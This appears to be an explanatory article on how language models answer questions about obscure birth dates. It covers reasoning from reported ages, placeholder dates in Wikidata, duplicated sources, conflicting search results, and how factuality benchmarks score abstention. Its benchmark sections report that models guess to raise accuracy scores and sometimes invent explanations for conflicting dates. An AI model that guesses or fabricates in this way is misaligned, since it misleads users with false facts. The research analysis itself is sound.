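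Complete recall therefore measures whether a model reports the disagreement, not whether it can resolve it. A reply with both of Lindqvist's dates would count as complete even if it called 1 January 1952 the more likely one. That reply would still give the user a reason to look for the obituary, unlike one with only the directories' date.

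## Working out a birth date from reported ages and conflicting web pages

A web search can supply facts that a model never stored, but it may miss the page with the right answer. Suppose a search for Marta Lindqvist misses her obituary and returns only the two newspaper articles, the database entry and the three directories. The only full birth date on those pages is 1 January 1952, which is false. The articles don't give a birth date, but the ages they report show that the directories are wrong.

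### What two reported ages establish

Someone aged 38 has had a 38th birthday but not yet a 39th. So a person aged a on date D was born after D minus (a + 1) years and no later than D minus a years:

D − (a + 1) years < date of birth ≤ D − a years

| Reported age | Earliest birth date | Latest birth date | Possible days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 on 3 March 1990 | 4 March 1951 | 3 March 1952 | 366 |
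| 43 on 20 December 1994 | 21 December 1950 | 20 December 1951 | 365 |
| Both | 4 March 1951 | 20 December 1951 | 292 |

If both ages are correct, Lindqvist was born in 1951. Someone born on 1 January 1952 would still have been 42 on 20 December 1994. The 1990 article alone doesn't rule out the 1952 date, because someone born then would have been 38 on 3 March 1990.

Subtracting 38 from 1990, as the database's compilers did, gives 1952, which is right only if the birthday falls on or before 3 March. Of the 366 birth dates that fit the 1990 article, 63 are in 1952 and the rest are in 1951. If birthdays are evenly spread over the year, the subtraction is right about 17 per cent of the time. The same method would be right 97 per cent of the time with the 1994 article, because nearly everyone has had their birthday by 20 December.

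The ages narrow Lindqvist's birthday only to 292 of the 365 days in 1951, so a guess has a 1 in 292 chance of being right. Reported ages could pin down the day only by coincidence, for example if one newspaper had given Lindqvist's age as 39 on 13 November 1991 and another had given it as 40 the next day. If n articles appear on random days of the year and all give correct ages, the possible birth dates span 2/(n + 1) of a year on average. That is 243 days for two articles, 66 for ten and 14 for fifty, and few little-known people have fifty articles about them.

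The interval also provides a check on dates from other sources. The obituary's date, 14 November 1951, falls inside it. A random date from a ten-year period would fall inside it only 8 per cent of the time, but a random date from 1951 would do so 80 per cent of the time. The ages therefore support the obituary's year but give little support for the exact day, since 13 November would fit just as well.

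All this assumes that the ages are right. Some public figures, or their publicists, take a year or two off their age. If Lindqvist had told both reporters she was a year younger than her real age, the interval would be a year too late and nothing in the articles would show it. A mistake in only one article is easier to notice. If the 1994 article had given her age as 41, the two intervals would not overlap, so at least one age would have to be wrong. Delays between interview and publication matter less in her case. Even if the reporter had noted her age 62 days before the 1990 article appeared, the year would still be 1951.

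### How a wrong year becomes an exact date

A reader of the directories can't tell that their exact date began as an age in a newspaper and then became a year before it became a full date. Real databases have the same problem. Wikidata, a database maintained by volunteers, stores a date as a timestamp and a code for its precision. According to Wikidata's *Help:Dates*, 9 means that only the year is known, 10 the month and year, and 11 the full date. One date in the record of the poet Adam Mickiewicz has the timestamp "+1838-01-01T00:00:00Z" and the code 9. It means 1838, but a program that ignores the code will get 1 January 1838.

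Users of the data have run into this repeatedly. One person asked on Open Data Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, how to separate real 1 January dates from incomplete ones, because a query had returned "2019-01-01" for a death known only to the year. A user called D063520 reported that Wikidata had exported a birth in the "20th century" as 1 January 2000. The computer scientist Heiko Paulheim (2014) raised the general problem on a mailing list about web data. He understood the standard date format to require a day and a month even when only the year was known, and he thought "1997-01-01" was the wrong way to express a year alone.

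Wikidata can also store a year with zeros for the day and month. A bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikidata's developers track faults, describes a person with two birth dates in 1874 that differed only in having zeros or ones for the day and month. A program that ignored the precision codes could mistake this for a disagreement between sources. Zeros also cause trouble for other software because "2006-00-00" is not a valid date in the international standard. A programming library documented on pkg.go.dev converts such dates to a valid form and stores the precision separately.

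On 2 February 2022, Wikidata listed 23,879 people with a birth date of 1 January, compared with 10,999 for 2 January and 10,972 for 3 January. More than half of the 1 January dates are therefore probably default dates rather than real birthdays. Editors had marked 1,649 of the 1 January dates as deprecated, meaning that they should not be used, compared with six for 2 January.

Not all of the excess 1 January birth dates are errors. *Help:Dates* lists five reasons a birth date may appear as 1 January: the person was born that day, an official registered the birth under that date, officials knew only the year and used 1 January, a database stores all year-only dates as 1 January, or a conversion between databases added the day and month. A model that finds "1 January" on a web page usually can't tell which reason applies.

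An editor could avoid these problems in Wikidata by entering Lindqvist's birth as 1951 with year precision, adding 4 March as the earliest date and 20 December as the latest, and noting that the year comes from a reported age. Whether those details reach a chatbot depends on the websites that copy the entry.

### What Wikipedia lets its editors infer

Wikipedia has a template, a piece of reusable page code, for people whose age is known but whose birth date is not. For someone aged 50 on 12 August 2023, it displays "1972 or 1973". Using the age reported in the 1990 article, it would display "1951 or 1952" for Lindqvist.

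Wikipedia's *Template:Birth based on age as of date/doc* advises against using the template when two reported ages settle the year. In its example, a man who was 39 on 1 May 2020 and 40 on 1 August 2020 must have been born between 2 May and 1 August 1980. The template is also less precise than the rule for reported ages. For someone aged 50 on 31 December 2024, it displays "1973 or 1974", although the person must have been born in 1974.

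Wikipedia's no original research policy bans conclusions that no source states, but it exempts simple calculations. For living people, a 2024 version of its biographies of living persons policy forbids editors to extrapolate a date of birth through original research. Together, the rules seem to allow an editor to work out a birth year from a reported age, or narrow it to two years, but not to guess a day.

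When independent, reliable sources give different birth dates for a living person, Wikipedia's policy requires editors to include all of them rather than pick the one they think most likely. Dates from three directories that copied one database don't all need to be included, because the directories are not independent of each other and may not be reliable. The policy also warns about circular reporting, in which an outside publication takes a claim from Wikipedia and editors then cite that publication to support the claim.

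Privacy is another reason to leave out a date. Editors may give a living person's full birth date only if reliable sources have published it widely, or if sources linked to the person suggest that they don't mind. They may not take it from public records, and if the person is barely notable enough for an article, they should give only the year. Careful editors may therefore leave out the very date that a chatbot is looking for, and the pages that do give a full date may be less careful ones. (Lindqvist is dead, so the policy would cover her for two years after her death at most.)

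### Whether models count copies as separate sources

Someone who sees the same date in three directories may take this as confirmation, just as a vote among models can count a shared error as agreement. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether language models make this mistake with news reports. They showed four models claims about invented people and reports from invented outlets, then asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how many of 80 false claims the models accepted.

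| What the model was shown | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | phi4 (14 billion) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
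| The same, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Without any report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The two small models accepted a claim far more often after three copies from different outlets than after one report, and a note that the copies were a single source made no significant difference. Both accepted claims less often after ten copies than after three. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report.

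Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, was not significantly more likely to accept a claim when it was given three copies of a report instead of one. When the prompt included a note that the copies had one source, it rejected or declined to judge every claim, but search results don't usually include such a note. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, so it might be more likely to accept a claim from three directories with different layouts than from three identical pages.

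The experiment shows that the number and wording of reports can change a model's answer even when all the information comes from one place. It didn't test whether copies would outweigh Lindqvist's obituary, because none of the reports contradicted the claim. The models also had no way to know whether a claim about an invented person was true, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones.

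Copies are common in real news. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. They treat this as a minimum, since their sample contained only about 28 per cent of the full collection and probably missed many copies. In 150 pairs that they checked with an AI assistant's help, the most common reasons were that both outlets had printed the same news agency story or had the same owner. Twenty-seven of the pairs were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

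One remedy is to group copies and show the model only one report from each group. Comparing their wording identified 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues added a second check, which measures how many of the names in a later report were missing from an earlier, similar one. They tested both checks on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted claims. Without the checks, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 per cent of the false claims. With them, it accepted 9 per cent for copies and 14 per cent for rewrites. When the rewrites also contained invented details, it still accepted 34 per cent.

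The second check recognised only 17 per cent of real articles that drew on the same source without copying its text. Directory entries would be hard for either check, because an entry with just a name, an occupation and a date contains almost nothing to compare. In Lindqvist's case, the date may be a better clue, because it falls on 1 January and its year is 1990 minus 38.

### When an answer cites several pages

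Chatbots that search the web often cite several pages to support an answer. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed the service's own check for correctness, but 33.2 per cent cited several pages that traced back to the same original source.

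To measure this, Zhao and colleagues ask up to six questions about each answer, in order:

1. Does it cite a relevant page for its main claim?
2. Do at least two cited pages support the claim?
3. Do those pages go back to at least two independent sources?
4. Does the answer notice any disagreement among the pages found?
5. If the pages agree, does it avoid claiming too much or too little? If they disagree, does it attribute each version to its source?
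6. If they disagree, does it weigh the sources' authority, how recent they are and whether they are consistent?

The score is the number of the first question that an answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all. A chatbot that gave Lindqvist's true birth date and cited only the obituary would score 2. One that gave the false date of 1 January 1952 and cited the three directories would score 3, because it cites more pages. Zhao and colleagues stress that their score measures how well the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, so it is meant to be used with a test of correctness.

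An answer could score higher by making 1951 its main claim and then explaining why it rejects the directories' date. The obituary gives the year as 1951, and the two articles independently support it.

Models can learn to use sources better in this sense. Zhao and colleagues kept the search results fixed and trained Qwen3-8B to write answers that scored well. Its average score, as judged by a different model, rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

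### Pages that disagree

Pan and colleagues tested whether models recall conflicting accounts from memory. When a search returns both the obituary and the directories, the model doesn't need to recall the conflicting dates because both are in the text it reads, but its answer may still leave one out.

Early tests of this used short texts. *WikiContradict* (2024) contains 253 cases built from passages that Wikipedia's editors had marked as contradictory. Each case has only two passages, averaging 43 words, and they always contradict each other, so a model that reported a conflict every time would seem to do very well.

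Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, NatConfQA, in *Consensus or Conflict?*. They took climate and health claims for which fact-checkers had gathered evidence on both sides, and had two people write questions and mark which answers conflicted. The test has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. Each question comes with an average of 5.6 passages of about 250 words, which is closer to what a search would return.

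Nachshoni and colleagues gave the questions to eight leading models from 2024 and 2025 and measured the share of conflicting answer pairs that each model presented as conflicting in its reply. With an ordinary prompt, the share ranged from 37.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 67.8 per cent for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When the prompt also told the models to look for conflicts and point them out, every model's share rose by 7.5 to 27.6 percentage points.

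Questions that mixed conflicting and compatible answers were the hardest. The models found 46 per cent of the conflicts in them on average, and 53 per cent with the extra instruction. A search for Lindqvist would return such a mixture. The obituary's date is compatible with both reported ages. The directories' date is compatible with the 1990 age and the database's year but conflicts with the 1994 age.

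An annotator then examined 160 replies from four of the models and found errors in half of them. These were the main kinds, with examples of how each might look for Lindqvist when a search finds all seven pages:

| Error | Share of faulty replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving only one answer | 42% | "She was born on 1 January 1952" |
| Merging the answers into a vaguer one | 17% | "She was born in the early 1950s" |
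| Inventing an explanation | 13% | "She was born on 14 November 1951, but her birth was registered on 1 January 1952" |
| Not answering | 5% | "Sources discuss her life and work" |

The invented explanation may be the most misleading of these. It sounds plausible because officials sometimes register births under 1 January, but none of the seven documents supports it. Some models also averaged conflicting numbers. The date halfway between Lindqvist's two birth dates is 8 December 1951, which fits both reported ages but appears in no source.

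Telling a model to look for conflicts slightly lowered the quality of its answers to questions without any, by up to 5.5 points on a 100-point scale in the four models tested. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) also reports that explicit prompting helps. Its test sorts conflicts in search results by type and defines how a model should respond to each, since a disagreement between opinions needs a different reply from a conflict between an outdated fact and a current one.

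Reporting a conflict isn't always enough, because a model can sometimes resolve it. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, a 2025 study, reports that information about the sources' credibility helps models do this. Credibility would probably favour Lindqvist's obituary over the directories, but the reported ages are better evidence because they rule out 1 January 1952 without anyone having to judge which website is more trustworthy. NatConfQA doesn't test this kind of reasoning, because the model's task is to report the answers found in the passages, not to decide between them.

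### Pages about someone else

Two pages can also give different birth dates because they describe different people. A search for the sculptor Marta Lindqvist might return mostly pages about an imaginary swimmer of the same name, born on 9 August 1988. Both women's dates would be correct, and it would be a mistake to treat them as conflicting dates for one person.

Researchers studied the problem of shared names before chatbots were common. *Namesakes* (2021) collects 58,862 mentions of people and things that share names, taken from Wikipedia and news articles, to test whether software can tell which one a text means. *Who's Who* (2024) tests language models with questions about Wikipedia subjects that have identical names. It asks about properties they all have, such as date of birth, using five wordings for each property. The model receives a passage about each namesake, so a question like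 "When was Marta Lindqvist born?" has several correct answers.

When two people share a name, a good reply gives each birth date with a description of the person it belongs to. If the user asks about a sculptor, the model should ignore pages about a swimmer with the same name. This may be difficult when a page gives only a name and an age.

Reported ages can also help tell apart people who share a name. If an article of 1 June 2010 gives Marta Lindqvist's age as 21, that person was born between 2 June 1988 and 1 June 1989. This is more than 36 years after the sculptor's interval, so the article is almost certainly about someone else. The check wouldn't catch a namesake of about the same age. If the 1994 article had been about a different woman born in 1951, the calculation would combine two people's ages and might still produce a believable interval.

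### Wording an answer when the day is unknown

If a search finds only the two articles and the directories, the evidence supports a year and an interval but no day. An answer should give what the evidence supports and show where it comes from. It should say "born in 1951" rather than "born around 1951", which would suggest that 1950 and 1952 are also possible.

| Pages found | A supported answer |
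|---|---|
| The three directories | "Three directories give 1 January 1952, but they may share a source, and 1 January is often a placeholder when only the year is known." |
| The 1990 article | "She was born in 1951 or 1952, since a newspaper gave her age as 38 on 3 March 1990." |
| Both articles | "She was born in 1951, between 4 March and 20 December, according to the ages in two newspaper articles. I found no reliable source for the exact day." |
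| Both articles and the obituary | "Her obituary gives 14 November 1951, which fits her age in two newspaper articles. I found no second source for the exact day." |

General instructions to be careful don't necessarily produce such answers. A prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026) sensibly tells a model to hedge where documents vary, attribute information to them and acknowledge conflicting views, but it also tells the model not to infer anything beyond what the documents state. Neither newspaper article states a birth year, so a model that followed this strictly could not give 1951 as Lindqvist's birth year unless it found the obituary. It would do better to calculate the year and explain how, so that the user can check it.

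If the search also finds the directories, the answer should mention the birth date they give, because the user may well come across it later. One more sentence is enough: "Three directories give 1 January 1952, but then she would have been 42, not 43, when the 1994 article appeared."

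## How factuality benchmarks score an unknown birth date

A model asked for Marta Lindqvist's birth date could give the true and useful reply "She was born in 1951, but I don't know the day." In SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, that reply would earn no credit, the same as "I don't know".

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues say most scoring rules reward guessing. Developers advertise benchmark scores and use them to judge new versions, so such a rule can also affect how models answer users.

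### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues had human annotators write questions with a single, indisputable answer that doesn't change over time. Each annotator linked to a web page that supported the answer, then looked at replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of the replies was wrong, the annotator had to write a different question. A second annotator then answered the question independently. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites.

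Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so SimpleQA, like PopQA and WikiProfile, mostly covers subjects that Wikipedia covers too.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimate from the disagreements that about 3 per cent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, some because reputable sources contradict each other. For example, history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

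A program based on ChatGPT grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If there were a question about Lindqvist's birth date, the rules would probably lead to these grades:

| Reply | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but I think 14 November 1951" | Correct | The full date is there, and the rules allow hedging |
| "14 November 1951, or possibly 1 January 1952" | Incorrect | A wrong date counts as a contradiction even if the model hedges |
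| "She was born in 1951" | Not attempted | The reply is true but incomplete |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | The reply gives no date |

ElephantBench, which accepts both documented dates, would give the second reply full marks.

### People the checks leave out

A question about Lindqvist's birth date would probably not get into SimpleQA. If one annotator found the obituary and the other found a directory, their answers would differ. If both found only the obituary, their answers would match but come from a single website. The question would be most likely to get in if each annotator found a different directory. They would then agree on 1 January 1952, two websites would support it, and the false date would become the official answer.

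The checks are necessary because nobody can grade replies fairly without a reliable answer. But they tend to exclude people whose birth dates are contested or appear on only one page, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model gives the correct birth date for 450 of 500 well-documented people and 50 of 500 little-known ones, a score of 50 per cent. If the checks keep 400 of the well-documented people and 20 of the little-known ones, and the model's accuracy within each group stays the same, its score rises to 86 per cent.

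Models scored much lower than that when SimpleQA came out, because the annotators had discarded questions that were too easy for OpenAI's models. That made the questions harder, but it didn't make their subjects as obscure as Lindqvist. For example, one question asks for a rare detail about a famous country singer, the exact day on which the US record industry certified one of Carrie Underwood's albums as gold.

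### Other tests of recall

Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and reconciling the sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the models tested, 55.6 out of 100. These changes should make the benchmark's answers more reliable, but they can't restore questions about people whom SimpleQA's checks had already excluded.

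Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had a language model write the questions for its AA-Omniscience test from academic and industry sources. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). One of them, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, for which it removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and revised ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 private questions for this version. Each model answers them once, without tools such as web search.

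| | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4,326 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Source of questions | Human annotators, using web pages | A selection from SimpleQA | A language model, using academic and industry sources |
| Main score | Share correct, or F-score | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
| Effect of "I don't know" | No credit, but the F-score counts it half as heavily as a wrong answer | Counts half as heavily as a wrong answer | Neither adds nor subtracts points |

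FACTS Parametric is the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), language models judge the replies, and Google publishes only some of the questions. The suite's overall score is the average of this part and three others, which cover images, web search and faithfulness to supplied documents. A gain of four points on the closed-book questions therefore raises the overall score by one point, and a model with poor recall can make up for it by searching well.

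OpenAI's PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, so it is the closest of these tests to a question about Lindqvist. But OpenAI has kept the questions internal, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the people are or how many questions ask for a birth date.

### One hundred obscure birthdays

The choice of score can matter more than the choice of questions. A test might give the birth years of 100 little-known people and ask for their birthdays, so that each question has 365 possible answers. Model A answers 30 correctly and replies "I don't know" to the other 70. Model B gives the same 30 correct answers and guesses the rest at random. On average, guessing adds 70/365, or about 0.2, correct answers to B's total.

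| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all questions answered correctly) | 30.0% | 30.2% |
| Correct minus wrong | +30 | −39.6 |
| Share of the 70 unknown birthdays answered wrongly | 0% | 99.7% |
| F-score | 46.2% | 30.2% |

B gives about 70 false birthdays, yet on average its accuracy is very slightly higher. It has only a 17 per cent chance of guessing even one birthday correctly, but guessing never lowers its accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to discourage guessing.

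The F-score combines two percentages, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and the share of its attempted answers that are correct. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n questions not attempted,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as an abstention does, so A scores much better than B. But Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with the point, warn that a model can still raise its F-score by guessing whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure.

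Even less certain guesses can raise the F-score. Attempting one more question with a probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever p is greater than F/2. Model A, with an F-score of 46.2 per cent, would therefore gain on average from any guess with more than a 23 per cent chance of being right. Guessing a birthday at random would still lower its score on average, but answering would raise it if the model were 40 per cent sure of Lindqvist's.

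### Different scores, different winners

The choice of measure also changed the ranking of real models. The first three columns of figures in this table come from Wei and colleagues (2024), and the last two are calculated from those. The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is wrong answers as a share of all replies that aren't correct.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Correct minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
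|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −22.6 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −7.2 | 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 75.3% | 19.6% | −14.5 | 21% |

Of these three, GPT-4o has the highest accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the best balance of correct and wrong answers, and Claude 3 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate. GPT-4o also has the highest F-score, at 38.4 per cent against 35.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but their age isn't why the measures rank them differently.

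OpenAI published a similar comparison of two of its models in 2025. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent of the questions, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on only 1 per cent, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy even though it made nearly three times as many errors.

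o4-mini attempted 51 percentage points more of the questions than the other model, and its accuracy was two points higher. If the two models had stored the same facts, o4-mini's additional attempts would have been right only about 4 per cent of the time. But they are different models and may have stored different facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining.

### Stating the penalty in the question

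If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", abstaining is never the best choice. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded this way. The other, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its criteria suggest that an abstention may still score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

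They propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t.

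The table applies this to a model that is 40 per cent sure of Lindqvist's birthday and to model B from the earlier example. Model A would score 30 points at every target.

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 40% sure | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.4 | +30.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | −39.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | −179 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −598 |

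The first version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever it is more than 67 per cent sure, rather than 75 per cent.

Some national exams in India penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and Wei and colleagues suggested doing the same for SimpleQA. They noted that with a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero, because none was right on 90 per cent of the questions it attempted.

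Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as an exam paper does. One model could then, in principle, score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers. When the penalty is hidden, a model can't adjust to it, and different penalties favour different models.

They also propose building the targets into mainstream benchmarks instead of writing more hallucination tests. A developer whose model does well on one hallucination test but falls in dozens of accuracy rankings has little reason to keep it cautious. The problem remains with web search, because a model that searches for a birth date and finds nothing still scores better on an accuracy test if it guesses.

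### Objections to penalties

A model can do well on a benchmark that penalises wrong answers by answering few questions. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best model scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100, and only three models scored above zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero, higher than all but those three. The hallucination rate is even easier to lower this way. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

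*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, compares two small models that each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8 per cent of its subjects. Llama-3.1-8B abstained more often and had a hallucination rate of 30 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. But such caution may leave users with fewer answers. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models that abstain also tell users how to find reliable information. For Lindqvist, a model could suggest looking for an obituary. That would help the user more than a bare refusal, but it would not raise any of the scores above.

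Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are crude categories. A birth date one day off is penalised as much as one 40 years off. They also concede that any particular target is somewhat arbitrary. The right penalty depends on what the user will do with the date. A genealogist collecting leads may welcome a guess that an encyclopaedia editor would reject.

Penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of errors in the answer key. If 3 of 100 official answers are false, a model that gives the true answer to every question loses only 3 points on accuracy. With a penalty of 9 it loses 30, because on each faulty question it misses the point it deserved and loses nine more. A benchmark whose official answer for Lindqvist was 1 January 1952 would penalise a model heavily for giving her real birthday. Penalties therefore make it more important to check the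 sources, and stricter checks are likely to exclude still more little-known people.

A stated target also works only if the model can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models for their confidence as a percentage, the models were more accurate when they reported higher confidence, but they were consistently overconfident. A model told to answer only when it is more than 75 per cent confident might therefore answer many questions on which its real chance of being right was much lower. Researchers could detect this by giving a model the same questions with several targets and comparing its accuracy at each. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models would pass such a test.

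The objection that models can lower their hallucination rate by abstaining is the easiest to answer. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy next to the hallucination rate, so readers can see when a model abstains on everything. Errors in answer keys are harder to deal with, particularly for people like Lindqvist.

### Results from October and November 2026

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. These are their hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1, with the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers:

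| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate | Month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% | October |

The OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Claude figure comes from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The two Gemini models had the lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* at the start of November.

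A rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of a model's answers are false. It means that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59 per cent of the time and otherwise abstained or answered only in part. We can work out the share of all questions that a model got right, a, from its hallucination rate, h, and its net score, s, which is correct minus wrong:

a = (s + h) / (1 + h)

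Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, so a is (0.48 + 0.50)/1.50, or about 65 per cent. The next table gives approximate results for three models. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis published the accuracy, so the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
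| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Ranking the three models by net score reverses their ranking by accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers and the most wrong ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon gave an answer, it was right about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1.

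Hallucination rates can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Both figures come from the first version of the test, so the later 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models are guessing more again.

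Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, is a poor guide to whether a new model guesses more. It gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15 per cent, with 10 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations, so a model that abstained on every question would still get a third of the credit for that benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Google's November model scored one point more on the index than Gemini 4 Carbon. A rise of 20 percentage points in a model's hallucination rate would lower its index score by only one point.

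### From benchmark questions to little-known people

None of these rates comes from questions about people like Lindqvist. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, says the test measures knowledge relevant to industries and academic disciplines, in contrast to "trivia style" knowledge. A model that readily abstains on tax law questions may still invent a birth date, particularly if the person's name is familiar from other texts.

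The prompt in *Beyond Confidence* also encourages caution by stating that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer. Few people add such an instruction when they ask a chatbot for a birthday, but many use a chatbot that can search the web, which the test doesn't allow.

Nor would a general tendency to abstain necessarily stop a model from giving a false date that it had learned from the directories.

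Even if the rates carried over, a low rate would not make the dates reliable. In the earlier example of 1,000 people as obscure as Lindqvist, each model has learned 20 of the birth dates and gives them correctly. Suppose each model gives false dates for the other 980 at its published hallucination rate.

| Hallucination rate | True dates given | False dates given | Share of given dates that are true |
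|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 20 | 578 | 3% |
| 50% | 20 | 490 | 4% |
| 11% | 20 | 108 | 16% |
| 4% | 20 | 39 | 34% |

The most cautious model gives over 500 fewer false dates than the least cautious one, but about two-thirds of the dates it gives for these people are false.
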